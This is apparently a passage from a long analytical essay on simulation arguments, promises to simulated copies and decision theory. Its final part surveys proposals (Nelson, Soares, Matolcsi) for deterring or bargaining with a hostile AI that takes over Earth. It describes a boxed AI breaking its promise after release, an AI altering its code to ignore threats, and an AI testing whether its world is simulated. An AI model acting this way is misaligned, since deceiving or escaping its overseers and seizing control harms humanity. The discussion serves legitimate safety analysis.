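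Thomas also gives an argument that we are very probably simulated that doesn't require confidence that simulations are common. It uses the number of simulated people we should expect for each unsimulated one *on the assumption that we are not simulated*. If this expected ratio is high, he proves that the odds of our being simulated are at least as high, given a principle of indifference and a suitable choice of whom to count as being in our position. For example, suppose that unsimulated people should think there is a 1 percent chance that their descendants will simulate a million people for each unsimulated one, and otherwise expect no simulations. The expected ratio is 10,000, so the odds that we are simulated are at least 10,000 to 1.

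Carlsmith objects that anyone who accepts that she would almost certainly be simulated in a world with a million simulations should think it almost impossible that she is unsimulated *and* lives in such a world. So she can't keep giving that combination 1 percent. She might instead give 99 percent to there being no simulations and divide the remaining 1 percent among the million and one people she could be if there are a million. Her credence that she is simulated is then just under 1 percent.

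SIA and SSA give these two answers when p is 1 percent and N is a million. Thomas doesn't assume SIA, but his mathematics holds either way. Carlsmith disputes that an unsimulated person should expect a high ratio. People who hear of crmflynn's plan and dislike its conclusion can also use his objection to avoid it, by becoming more doubtful that the heavens will ever run, much as Adam becomes doubtful that he will have a child. They can't do this once the machines are visibly running.

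### How the inhabitants fare

All of this, like crmflynn's table, concerns the probability of being simulated and leaves open whether a heaven follows. Suppose that for each original world there are four simulated ones, of which one has a heaven and three end at death. Someone who might be in any of the five has a 20 percent chance of heaven. If she learns that computing is cheaper than she thought, so that there are eight simulated worlds in the same proportions, her chance of heaven rises to 2/9, or 22 percent. If she learns instead that heaven-builders are more active than she thought, so that there are four additional simulated worlds, all with heavens, it rises to 5/9, or 56 percent. In both cases there are now nine worlds, and her credence that she is simulated rises from 80 to 89 percent.

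crmflynn saw the distinction. When the possibility of simulated *hells* came up, he said that it gave people more reason to make good simulations, as someone might pour white marbles into an urn to lower the odds of drawing a black one. He also hoped for laws that would require an afterlife.

But people in a simulation have little evidence of whether their simulators are kind, because until they die, a simulation with a heaven looks just like one without. They can only guess at the simulators' motives, and the motive crmflynn describes is one of several. Some simulators would have no use for an afterlife. A critic on the thread suggested, for example, that future historians might run our century repeatedly, changing one thing each time, as biologists grow bacteria under different conditions.

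They would also get far more simulations for their money. If a year in heaven costs as much to compute as a year on Earth, a heaven a thousand times as long as a life makes each simulated person 1,001 times as expensive. With equal budgets, the historians run 1,001 lives for every one that the heaven-builders run, and a person's chance of heaven is about 0.1 percent. The builders could offer shorter heavens to more people. For the same budget, they could give 91 people an afterlife ten times as long as their first life, which raises the chance to about 8 percent. The expected length of the afterlife hardly changes, since it is about one lifetime in the first case and 0.8 in the second. (This calculation doesn't appear on the thread, and it would come out better for the builders if heaven were cheaper to simulate than Earth.)

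So the most useful evidence for crmflynn would be that people who have this technology choose to use it for the welfare of those they simulate when they could use it for something else. Growing interest in simulation could, by itself, even be bad news if most of it came from the historians.

### Turchin's rescue of past sufferers

One commenter on crmflynn's post tried to reduce the idea to its simplest form. A man knows that he will be fired tomorrow unless a quantum event with a 1 in 1,000 chance prevents it. He makes millions of simulations of himself as he is now, and the event happens in all of them. He is then almost certain to keep his job.

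Yudkowsky had posed a similar puzzle in *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009). A computer program with a mind like ours holds a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. It has an operator pause it before the draw. If the ticket loses, the operator wakes it. If the ticket wins, the operator makes a trillion copies, lets them all enjoy the news for ten seconds, and merges them back into one. If each outcome is weighted by its number of copies, winning has a weight of a trillion times a billionth, or 1,000, against about 1 for losing, so the program should expect to wake up and find that it has won.

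Yudkowsky was reluctant to accept that anyone could win a lottery this way, but he didn't like the alternatives either. Bostrom suggested to him that the program should expect to be a winner five seconds after waking and a loser fifteen seconds after waking. But no winner becomes a loser in between, so this breaks the ordinary rule for combining probabilities over time. The remaining alternative is to deny that there is any fact about which future person one should expect to be, but then even expecting to wake up tomorrow as oneself makes no sense.

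In *Back to the Future*, Turchin accepts the first answer and wants to use it to relieve suffering, including that of people long dead. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) cites a 2018 LessWrong post by him on the subject. He worries mainly about *s-risks*, possible futures with suffering on an enormous scale, such as one in which a malevolent AI tortures people without end. He assumes that every possible world exists, which would mean that this is happening somewhere and nobody can reach the victims.

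Turchin begins with one moment of someone's agony. A benevolent AI in another world creates 1,000 versions of the victim's next moment, in which she remembers the agony but the pain has begun to fade. Each version continues into a happy life. The malevolent AI creates its own next moment, in which the torture goes on. The victim now has 1,001 continuations, and all but one are happy. If remembering being her is all it takes for a future person to be her, she should be 99.9 percent confident that relief is coming. The benevolent AI repeats this for each later moment of torture. It can't know who is suffering in worlds it can't observe, so it has to create continuations for every possible mind. Turchin proposes that many such AIs divide up the work.

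The plan fails if bodily continuity matters to identity, or if copies on a computer count for less than the original. It also requires benevolent AIs to greatly outnumber malevolent ones, because a malevolent AI could use the same method to draw people out of paradise. Turchin suggests that a victim who is unsure about the philosophy might still give the plan a 10 to 50 percent chance of working, and he points out that many cancer treatments have lower odds of success.

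Suppose that the torture lasts for 100 moments. The benevolent AI can't interfere with any of them, so all 100 still happen, but the rescue changes how many more the victim should expect. In the first moment, she would expect 99 more without the rescue. With it, she should expect about 0.001 more if she counts all her continuations equally.

An earlier version of the plan would have increased suffering. *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, a forum post by Turchin, had the benevolent AI copy each moment of agony 1,000 times before relieving it, which would turn 100 moments of torture into 100,100. Turchin defended this by saying that very brief pain hardly counts. One reader answered that a tenth of a second of pain is about a tenth as bad as a second of it, and another said the plan looked just like torturing people at random. Turchin then changed the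 plan so that the AI would create only the moments that come after the agony.

That change also alters the reasoning. When jimrandomh's rescuer reruns a bad day, a person living through that day may be in one of the reruns. Under Turchin's revised plan, nobody reruns it. The rescued people remember the agony without having gone through it, so anyone in agony can be sure that she isn't one of them. She is in Ada's position on the Sunday before the scan, and whether she has anything to look forward to depends on whom she counts as her future self. But the plan avoids the main drawback of a rescue simulation, which is the extra bad days. The earlier example of a rescue came to −50 because it included nine of them. Without them, the same nine sequels come to 9 × 10 − 5, or +85.

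Readers of the forum post objected that the person who suffered still suffered, and that the plan only shifts expectations. Turchin conceded that the number of suffering moments wouldn't go down. But he replied that a theory that only adds up pain wasn't designed to measure how long any one person has to bear it, and that for that person, a way out of every moment of suffering would be a salvation.

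His reply is somewhat persuasive if one accepts his view of identity, since most people would prefer a second of agony to an hour. But the victim gets no comfort from the plan while she suffers, unless she already believes in it. A reader noted that the AI can't change what she expects without changing her state of mind, and then the people it creates would no longer be continuations of her.

The happy lives are real benefits in any case, but they would be just as good for people who remembered no agony. Turchin answered that the relief of being saved is a great happiness, and that malevolent AIs might give up torture if they knew they would lose their victims. The reader who had raised the objection replied that one could simulate people who believe they have just been saved, if that makes for the best life.

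## What a public promise can do that a private one cannot

The victims in Turchin's plan get no comfort from a rescue they have never heard of. Ada's promise raises the wider question of who has to know about it for it to work. So far she has told nobody. If she published it, its readers could include her friends, her executors, strangers who may one day run simulations of her, and people who wish her ill.

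### A promise that nobody reads

If Ada runs the simulations herself, nobody else needs to know about her promise. A simulated Ada's choice on Wednesday matches the original's because the two think alike, so neither has to read the other's announcement. A diary entry is enough to remind the older Ada of the promise, but she still has to keep it.

Publishing the promise can make her more likely to keep it. Suppose a private promise raises the chance that she treats her copies well from 10 to 30 percent, and publishing it raises the chance to 60 percent. Since the kind policy is worth 17 more than the harsh one, the extra 30 percentage points add 5.1 in expected value in the world with copies. On Wednesday, the expected gain is about 2.6 under SSA and 4.6 under SIA.

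But reputation only has this effect if people find out what she does. Ada gains 10 by choosing harsh runs over kind ones. If she would lose 15 from disgrace and there is an even chance that anyone will find out, her expected loss is 7.5, so she breaks her word. The chance of discovery has to be above two in three for her to keep it, and a machine in a basement is easy to hide. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative proposals for living alongside conscious software, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest using a digital mind as an inspector. It would get full access to a private computer, report only whether a crime is going on there, and discard its memory of everything else. Anyone could read its source code to check how it works. With such an inspector, Ada would keep her promise even if she stood to lose only 11 from disgrace.

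Publicity can also persuade a selfish follower of CDT in the middle of the copied week, who had refused to bind herself because of an expected loss of less than half a point. If her friends admire her for promising in public, CDT counts their admiration because the promise causes it. She enjoys it this week whether she is the original or a copy with simulated friends, so admiration worth half a point is enough to change her mind. The original reasons the same way, so the copies may get their pleasant life because she wanted to be admired.

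Ada could also bind her later self in secret, by having an AI system enforce her promise. Bostrom and Shulman imagine people building such systems, which they call "treaty bots", to enforce agreements. They think someone might more easily trust a treaty bot built for her own use than one shared with a rival.

### Someone who can read her anyway

People can sometimes predict what someone will do even if that person hasn't announced it. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, claims that an FDT agent who faces an accurate predictor considers her own decision process as transparent as a public commitment. Topper calls this *costless commitment*, because such an agent doesn't need a binding device, and adds that it works better the more accurate the predictor is.

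The idea resembles reputation. Cheating usually hurts the cheat later, when people have heard what she did. If people can partly see what she is planning, the plan hurts her in the same encounter, because they trust her less before she has done anything. Topper thinks people are partly transparent in this way, and points out that poker players would otherwise have no reason to study each other's faces.

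In Topper's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver judges correctly 70 percent of the time, and the hitchhiker values being left in the desert at −$1,000,000. If she is someone who would pay, she expects 0.7 × (−1,000) + 0.3 × (−1,000,000), or −$300,700. If she would refuse, she expects −$700,000. The driver could be much worse at his job than this. In the equivalent problem with two transparent boxes, Topper's formulas imply that leaving the small sum L behind is the better policy when the predictor's accuracy is above

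H/(2H − L)

where H is the large sum. With $10,000 and $1,000, the predictor has to be right about 53 percent of the time. With $10,000 and $9,000, he has to be right 91 percent of the time.

Topper also ran computer simulations in which agents met in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, and those who earned more were more likely to reproduce. Two cooperators got 7 each, and two defectors got 4 each. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. Before choosing, each agent received an imperfect signal of what kind of agent the other was. When the signal was right 60 percent of the time or less, cooperating was never worthwhile for the FDT agents, and they spread no faster than the unconditional defectors who stood in for CDT. At around 65 percent they began to do better, and eventually they dominated. In the program, two FDT agents who receive the same signal choose alike,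 so the runs illustrate what follows from that link but don't test whether real people have it.

A commitment that takes nothing to make helps Ada only if someone treats her differently according to what they can tell about her. Her copies can't do that. But suppose she has to lease the machine from a company that turns away anyone it expects to be cruel, and the machine's other uses are worth 20 to her. If the company judges correctly with probability a, kindness is worth (20 − 5)a and cruelty is worth (20 + 5)(1 − a), so kindness is worth more when a is above 62.5 percent. In that case, a selfish Ada who follows FDT will be kind without making a promise to anyone.

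If the company is a worse judge than that, Ada no longer benefits from being kind, and she would need to bind herself in a way the company can check. An announcement alone won't convince the company, because a cruel customer would make the same one.

### What the copies know

All the copies made after Wednesday's promise remember it, whether or not Ada published it. A copy who had forgotten the promise would get the same treatment, but remembering it can comfort her. The memory is also useful when the copied period ends and her surroundings suddenly stop matching her life, because she may be terrified if she has no idea why, and the promise gives her an explanation.

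Ada's comfort during the week should depend on how much she trusts her original. If she expects her original to break the promise, thinking carefully about it might only worry her, and she would probably be calmer if she had never heard of simulations.

A secret sign wouldn't show Ada's copies that she, and not a stranger, is running them. Suppose the sign were a blue teapot on the table on their first morning. A stranger who can run Ada's mind can presumably find the sign in her memories and use it too, so she can't keep a promise private from a simulator who can read her copies' memories.

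A copy also gains little by publishing the promise herself, because her readers are simulated too. Hanson points out that a simulated person can influence the real world only through whoever is observing the simulation. If fear of disgrace keeps the older Ada honest, it is because the original Ada published the promise in base reality.

Some copies never make the promise. Suppose the older Ada also has a scan from the winter before, and runs copies from it that stop before that Wednesday. No announcement can reach them unless the simulator tells them about it, which would spoil the reproduction. A private promise still protects them if it covers every scan. If it doesn't, the older Ada could get around it by running only her winter scans. The younger Ada has no selfish reason to close this loophole, since on Wednesday she knows she isn't a copy who stopped earlier.

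A biological clone of Ada would inherit none of her memories. *You should make a deal with your clone today* (2019), a personal essay, reports that its writer has made a pact with any future human clones and urges readers to do the same. Those clones would have to read about the pact or hear of it from someone. A clone would also grow up with a different mind, so the writer's choice is much weaker evidence of what the clone would choose than Ada's choice is of what her copies would choose.

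### Copies rebuilt from records

A simulator without a brain scan might try to reconstruct Ada from documents. A LessWrong post, *Simulationist sympathetic magic*, suggests how someone could take advantage of this by resolving to write in her journal that a bird landed in her hand to eat a crust during her walk, whether or not it did. If she lives in a reconstruction based on that journal, the simulators may make the bird land. She has to keep the trick secret, because simulators who knew about it would discount her more unlikely reports. The poster had never tried it and didn't intend to.

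One commenter pointed out that if the simulated walker uses the trick too, she writes the same false note, and her journal matches the record without any bird. So the trick works only in simulations where the walker is different enough not to think of it.

A silent resolution has the opposite problem, because it leaves no note. Simulators could give the reconstructed Ada the right house and job but leave out the resolution. If she publishes it, they have a fact to match. Another commenter imagined simulators who restart the run whenever it departs from a known fact. In such a simulation, the run would continue past Wednesday only if Ada published her resolution.

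However, a published promise has the same flaw as the bird trick. The record would look the same whether the woman meant her promise or only wanted her friends' admiration, so the simulators can reproduce the announcement without reproducing her sincerity. Under EDT, a copy who finds herself publishing still has good evidence that her original published, but under FDT that counts only to the extent that both women reached the decision by the same reasoning. If the copy published because the simulators kept restarting her until she did, her reasoning had little to do with it.

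Publishing also has a drawback, since everything Ada writes about herself makes it easier for strangers to rebuild her. Someone on the same thread proposed doing the reverse, leaving so many unrelated and false notes that future archaeologists would struggle to reconstruct one's life.

### Strangers at the controls

Ada's private promise doesn't bind anyone else who simulates her. It also isn't evidence of how they will treat her copies, unless they reason much as she does. Bargains between simulators depend on that possibility. Suppose Ada will run three of the nine copies and strangers will run the other six. If she changes from harsh runs to kind ones, her three copies gain 20 each and she loses 10. The average for all ten women rises by (3 × 20 − 10)/10, or 5, instead of the 17 it would rise if she ran all nine copies. Now suppose she publishes a request, and it persuades the strangers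 to be kind in half the runs that would otherwise have been harsh. That adds (6 × 20 × 1/2)/10, or 6, so publishing more than doubles the promise's benefit, from 5 to 11.

A letter to unknown people decades from now may well persuade nobody. In a discussion of simulations with an afterlife, crmflynn suggested a stronger measure, which is to set up trusts that push for laws guaranteeing every simulated person an afterlife of a minimum length and quality. The laws could also forbid an AI to simulate human civilization for information unless it then moved the inhabitants to a heaven. Such trusts and laws could cause future copies to be treated better, so a follower of causal decision theory who cares about those copies can support them without deciding whether she is in a simulation. If she is herself a copy, though, her gift to a simulated trust is only evidence that her original gave too.

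Laws also need enforcing, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that an owner could create, imprison, mistreat or copy a digital mind against its will without anyone outside the computer knowing. They think society may need something like child protective services, and would have to be able to monitor privately owned computers. In 2023, however, they thought it was too early to call for government regulation.

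### Consenting in advance to being copied

A law against involuntary copying has to define what counts as consent. Writers on digital minds say more about whether a new mind consents to its work than about whether a person can agree beforehand to being copied. *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, discusses the second question directly. It argues that a "mindclone", a hypothetical conscious software copy made from a person's stored memories and ways of thinking, is the same person as the original, so the original's request is all the consent needed. It compares this request to agreeing to twenty-two operations on one's own face.

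Ada's case shows the problem with that argument. A surgical patient goes through the operation she consents to, but if Ada and her copies are one person, the older Ada can consent to the unpleasant experiments on behalf of all ten, get her +5, and leave the other nine to go through them.

More helpfully, IEET also allows a guardian or an ethics committee to consent on behalf of a mind that can't yet do so, provided they put its interests ahead of the experiment's success. That condition disqualifies the older Ada, who profits from harsh runs, and favours Ada on Wednesday, who doesn't know which of the women she is. If she consents before the scan, every copy will remember consenting. But IEET calls for donors to be told the risks first, and on that Wednesday nobody can tell her much about a machine that doesn't exist yet.

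Bostrom and Shulman doubt that informed consent reliably protects digital minds, even those as capable as human adults. A designer could engineer a mind to agree, or one unusually compliant individual could copy itself until the copies formed a huge exploited underclass. Someone who signs a blanket consent to copying runs a similar risk, because if one person in a thousand signs, simulators who want cheap subjects have good reason to copy her and leave the other 999 alone. *Digital Minds*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists copying among the things that could gravely violate a digital mind's rights, and describes servitude as a possible moral tragedy even when the servants consent enthusiastically.

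For this reason Bostrom and Shulman don't rely on consent alone. They say that people should design and treat AIs so that they are likely to approve of having been created, and should try not to create a mind that will probably be miserable, even if it would approve. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* finds their list too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as though it adapted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world its concepts don't fit. Consent may be one of those concepts, since a signature normally commits one person, who then lives with the result.

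If Ada publishes a consent at all, it should permit copies only on the terms of her promise. She could borrow another of Bostrom and Shulman's ideas, letting an earlier saved state of a mind see the effects of later changes to it and then approve or veto them. A simulator would wake a saved Ada from that Wednesday, show her how the other copies were faring, and stop if she objected. The terms would have to protect this Ada too, since she would also be a copy.

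### Rivals who read the promise

If Ada publishes her promise, people learn that she cares what happens to her copies. If she values a copy's welfare at a tenth of her own, a blackmailer who can credibly threaten to run nine copies harshly can get up to 9 from her (a tenth of the 90 that the copies would lose in total). If she had kept quiet, he might never have thought of threatening them.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger in general terms. It considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's past malice gave them the options they now have. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reputation to lose. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do.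 In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to throw out her steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve, but if both throw out their wheels, they crash.

Kokotajlo counts a commitment as "first" if the agent made it before learning of the other's commitment, whichever came earlier in time. Suppose Ada announces that she will never pay anyone who threatens her copies. A blackmailer who reads this before he commits himself has nothing to gain by threatening her. But if he bound himself to carry out his threat before hearing of her promise, her nine copies suffer and he still gets no money.

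The race also rewards each agent for committing early, when it knows less, even though the agents would do better as a group if they all thought for longer. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AIs think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies severely. They have slightly different ideas of a fair division, so a request that seems reasonable to one seems like bullying to the other. Years later they meet and end up in an all-out war.

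Making a promise public is meant to make it hard to break, which also makes a mistaken promise hard to correct. Ada might announce that she will never switch off a copy, and discover thirty years later that some of them want to be switched off. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless just after learning of the idea, and was later glad that he couldn't really commit to anything. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, particularly any that could remove the wish to reverse them. Ada could set a waiting period before her promise becomes binding, but if the copied part of her life fell within that period, the copied Ada would still be free to change her mind.

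Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. Responding to the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, he says an AI could make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, which people can't do. When a friend declared during a board game that he was committed to making Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo made a certain move, Kokotajlo didn't comply.

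Ada's promise is also a poor fit for the game of Chicken, because she isn't demanding anything of anyone. It would fit only if she also said what she will do to people who mistreat her copies. Blackmail is a more serious risk, because a blackmailer only needs to know that she cares about her copies.

Keeping quiet protects her from an ordinary blackmailer, but perhaps not from one who can carry out this threat, because anyone whose machine can run nine Adas can first run one and ask that copy what she would pay.

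| Who might know of the promise | How it works | Is a private promise enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's later self | Memory and resolve, with reputation added if she publishes | Yes, if she would keep it anyway |
| Copies made after the promise | They inherit the memory, and their choice matches the original's | Yes, if Ada runs them |
| Copies made from an earlier scan | The older Ada treats them well, though they know nothing about it | Yes, if Ada runs them and the promise covers every scan |
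| Biological clones | They read or hear about it | No |
| Copies rebuilt from records | Simulators match the published record | Only if the reconstruction happens to include it |
| An accurate predictor | The predictor reads Ada's way of deciding | Yes, but not if prediction is poor |
| Strangers who run simulations | Requests, trusts, laws and terms of consent | No, unless they reason as Ada does |
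| Rivals | They learn that she cares and threaten her copies | Yes, and it is safer unless they can simulate her |

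## Promises between agents who simulate each other, 2007–2025

If a stranger runs Ada's copies, she has to influence someone who owes her nothing and whom she will probably never meet. Most of the thinking about how to do this comes from the separate problem of restraining a future AI that nobody can control. In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested on the SL4 mailing list that people could restrain such an AI by promising to simulate it. The AI would be in Ada's position, unable to tell whether it was an original or a copy, and the people making the promise would be the strangers running the copies.

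### Nelson's promise to a hostile AI

Nelson describes two possible futures. In the first, people build a powerful AI in 2040 that is friendly to humanity. In the second, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out a certain calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. It has read the whole internet and is about to turn the Earth into computer hardware, which will kill everyone as a side effect. Nelson asks whether a person in 2007 can do anything to deter the rogue AI, supposing nobody can make the first future any more likely.

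Nelson's answer is a public promise about what he will do if the future goes well. In about 2050, he will ask the friendly AI to create the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals and observations, and run it until it believes it is about to decide whether to destroy mankind. If it goes ahead, he will shut it down before it finishes calculating C. If it instead makes itself friendly and calculates C harmlessly, he will let it finish. The rogue AI of 2040 will have read this promise on the internet, and it can't be sure that the year isn't really 2050.

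The plan needs an AI with a goal like C. A calculation finished inside a simulation is still finished, but an AI that wants paperclips might not count simulated ones. C is also a modest goal, so the AI gains little by taking the whole Earth. Suppose its chance of finishing is 99 percent if it takes the Earth and 95 percent if it doesn't. If it assigns probability s to being simulated, taking the Earth gives it a 0.99 × (1 − s) chance of success. Its chance is 0.95 if it holds back, so it should spare the Earth if s is above about 4 percent.

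In his Open Promise, also from 2007, Nelson left finding the best promise to a future AI. People promise to ask the AI which promise they *should* have made, and then to act as though they had made it. Keeping that promise must take no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources and must not require anything they consider blatantly unethical. The promise must also have been worth making, for example by lowering the chance of humanity's destruction from 50 percent to below 49.9995 percent. They owe nothing if no promise meets these conditions.

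People in the good future would have much the same temptation as the older Ada. They would have survived already, so they would be spending resources on an AI that never threatened them, to influence another AI in a future that didn't happen.

### Nelson's list of failures

In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), Nelson lists reasons an AI might be impossible to deter. It might destroy the world before it thinks about simulations. Flawed reasoning might lead it to dismiss the idea. Its programmers, sure that their own world is real, might build that assumption into it. An AI that evolved might have acquired the same assumption because it was useful. Nelson considers these cases irrational, because such AIs would on average achieve more of their goals if they took the possibility seriously.

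His other cases don't depend on a mistake. An AI that follows EDT might make many copies of itself. Its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation, or it might aim never to let anyone manipulate it. In the comments, Michael Vassar added that the AI might have reason to think it was in some other kind of simulation, where friendly behaviour isn't rewarded. Another reader suggested that it could test its surroundings by using enormous amounts of computing power.

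In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson also worried about the people making the promise. Simulating a rogue AI might be too expensive, the AI might escape, or later generations might consider it wrong to create a mind for this purpose. People might also keep a vague promise in the most convenient and least effective way. Or the promise might be unnecessary, because a friendly AI with an unusual decision theory would run the simulations whether or not anyone had promised to. Nelson also noted that humans never change their behaviour because of simulation arguments. If there is a good reason for this, it might apply to other intelligent agents too.

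Nelson thought the plan would probably fail but was perhaps worth trying anyway, given what was at stake.

### An AI that refuses to listen

A LessWrong commenter objected that the rogue AI could commit itself first in a commitment race. Before looking at the outside world, it could alter itself so that it can't understand threats of this kind. Anyone who later simulated it faithfully would have to simulate the alteration too, and would find that the threat has no effect.

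This works only if the simulators give up when they see that the AI isn't listening. If they would shut it down anyway, altering itself is a risk. Another commenter worked out when the risk is worth taking. With the figures above, the AI has to be more than 96 percent confident that it isn't simulated (0.95/0.99). It also has to decide this before it has read anything, so it doesn't yet know what anyone has promised.

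A mailing list poster using the name norman noman, along with others there, turned Nelson's deterrent into a form of cooperation. In their version, a friendly AI in one possible future and a rogue AI in another simulate each other, and each gives the other some of what it wants. This is *acausal trade*, an exchange between parties who can't interact, each acting on a model of the other. Neither party has to commit first. As one LessWrong commenter pointed out, the rogue AI can know that it is in base reality and still spare the Earth, if it cares about what the friendly AI will do for it in a world it can never reach.

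The rogue AI has two possible reasons to cooperate. It might be a copy and want good treatment for itself, or it might want more of C, or more paperclips, to exist *anywhere*. So far, Ada's reason for being kind to her copies has been of the first kind.

### Soares on why the AI wouldn't bother

In 2022, Nate Soares, who co-developed FDT, argued that the right decision theory wouldn't make a hostile AI generous. FDT agents cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want, though people who have read about FDT sometimes imagine that such agents are friendly to one another. If someone fills both of Newcomb's boxes without making any prediction, an FDT agent takes both. If its opponent in a prisoner's dilemma is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the agent defects.

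Soares's example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose people have locked it in a box, and it offers them half the universe if they let it out. They look at its code, give it a 50 percent chance of keeping its word, and decide to release it for an expected quarter of the universe. The AI then has no reason to keep its word, because they would have released a treacherous AI on the same evidence, and the treacherous one gets twice as many paperclips. To trade with it, they would have to understand it well enough that their decision depended on what it would actually do later. Soares thinks that anyone who understood minds that well could build a friendly AI instead.

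Soares also rejected plans that use simulations. He argued that people today can't build a simulation that would fool a superintelligence, and that they can't buy half the universe from an AI by offering its copies less than half. If they ran the simulations with resources the AI had given them, they could never offer more than it had given up. A sensible AI would also ignore threats to torture its copies. Some simulators elsewhere might want to reward an AI for sparing humanity, but Soares saw no particular reason to expect this.

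### Matolcsi's ten planets

David Matolcsi replied in 2024 that none of this applied to a version in which civilizations that build *aligned* AI, which wants what people want, use their resources to help those that fail. He proposes that if humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe, some people then simulate many societies on the verge of building AI. When a hostile AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators watch what it does.

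The AI passes the test if it stops anyone from building another dangerous AI, otherwise leaves people alone, and rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do so before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is simulated. If it passes, the simulators introduce themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people or starts testing whether its world is real, they stop it, and it can expect at most a computer to run on.

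An AI that takes over the real Earth doesn't know whether it is in one of these tests. If it spares the Earth, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. If s is its credence that it is simulated, sparing the Earth is the better choice when 10s is greater than 1 − s, that is, when s is above 1/11. Matolcsi thinks the simulators could easily run enough tests to push s above a half.

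The number of tests makes no difference to an AI that cares about the total number of paperclips across all worlds, because it only counts planets. Suppose humanity keeps control in a share w of all worlds and loses it in the rest. In each world where humanity wins, it gives the AI X planets in exchange for the AI sparing one planet in each world where humanity loses. The AI should accept if wX is greater than 1 − w. Matolcsi doesn't write the condition this way, but his argument implies it. If humanity wins in one world in ten, it has to give more than 9 planets in each winning world. If it wins in one world in a million, it has to give about a million, which is still a tiny fraction of what a civilization with billions of galaxies would own.

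People in the winning worlds might agree to these terms because they don't value every planet equally. Most of them would hardly miss the last million planets out of a vast number, but they would care a great deal about the survival of everyone on a second Earth. An AI that values every planet equally will give up one particular planet if it expects to gain more than one elsewhere on average.

Not everyone would have to contribute. Matolcsi thinks the AI would lose at most about a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe by sparing the Earth, even if working around people delayed its expansion by a year. Citing an estimate by Toby Ord, he says that a year's delay puts about one galaxy in five billion out of reach. Competition from expanding aliens might raise the loss to one part in a hundred million. If eight billion people owned equal shares of the reachable universe, eighty of them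 would own that much. He believes enough people would want to save their friends and families to raise ten times that amount.

Matolcsi offers less to an AI that kills many people while taking over, and two planets to one that leaves only a small population alive. He also wants every being in the simulations to end up glad to have been created. He would prefer to have actors, or convincing figures with no inner life, play the simulated people. If that isn't possible, he thinks the simulated people should get an afterlife good enough to make up for what they went through.

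### Whether the winners could afford it

Soares's main reply was that the winning worlds might be far too rare. Someone can be 20 percent confident that humanity will succeed without thinking that it succeeds in 20 percent of worlds like ours. The outcome might already be nearly settled, even though people don't know which way. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, if humanity is now 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² succeeds. If 10²² stars are within reach, the winners in that branch could secure only about a quarter of a star for each losing branch, even if they gave up every star they had.

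Matolcsi found this hard to reconcile with Soares's own work on making AI safe. Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, gave an example in which one researcher's work reduces the risk of disaster by one part in ten billion, and a single quantum accident determined whether that researcher was ever born. A few such accidents could then change the outcome in far more than one branch in 4 × 10²². Soares agreed that this was true of accidents decades ago, but not of those shortly before a disaster.

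So it matters how far back the winners are willing to go. If they help only people whose world split off from theirs last year, there may be almost no winners. If they help everyone whose world split off centuries ago, there are many more winners, but most of the people they help are strangers to them.

Greenblatt suggested treating the arrangement as insurance. He argued that a civilization that doesn't yet know how good it will be at building AI would want to join a scheme in which the successful members rescue the others. He thought that even if only 0.1 percent succeeded, they would have enough resources to rescue the rest. Soares replied that nobody sells cancer insurance to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour. He said the more competent civilizations would recognize the hopeless applicants and exclude them, though they might still help them out of charity. Greenblatt answered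 that the smoker would have wanted to sign up at the age of ten, before he started smoking. This is close to the question of whether the older Ada should follow the plan she would have made on Wednesday or act on what she has since learned.

Soares also pointed out that the winners wouldn't know what the hostile AI in a losing world wanted, which might be paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi thought the winners could pick an AI at random from those that people might have built. If a thousand kinds of AI are equally common, each controls a thousandth of the losing worlds and is rewarded in a thousandth of the winning ones, so the bargain is as good for each as if there were only one kind.

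As the two men began to settle the terms of a bet, Soares conceded that a hostile AI should take the deal if the simulations are convincing. He also accepted that the simulators might find real cases nearby, by waiting for an alien species to release its own hostile AI and then making that AI an offer. He still doubted that humanity's own winning branches would be the ones to compensate the AI.

### Whether they would pay

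Another problem is that nobody can make the winners keep their promises. One commenter advised Matolcsi to promise only that he would think carefully about the scheme later, since such trades might be dangerous. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, said that a commitment was impossible anyway. He described Matolcsi's promise as just his present self yelling at his future self, and said that a rich adult would ignore a childhood promise to spend all his money on comic books.

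Matolcsi replied that an adult might well spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures if he had solemnly promised to as a child. But Wei Dai expected people in the far future to be reluctant to give up even that fraction. An ordinary millionaire hardly notices his last few dollars because he has run out of good uses for them, whereas people trying to create as much value as possible would have a use for every planet. Matolcsi had foreseen a version of this problem. He wanted to make the promise because he was frightened at the time, but a million years later, with his friends all safe, he might no longer see why he should give ten good planets to an AI in a test.

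Another commenter pointed out that the AI doesn't need to be sure that the simulators will keep their word. If it thinks there is an even chance that they will, a promise of ten planets is worth five planets to it, and it should spare the Earth if s is above 1/6, rather than above 1/11.

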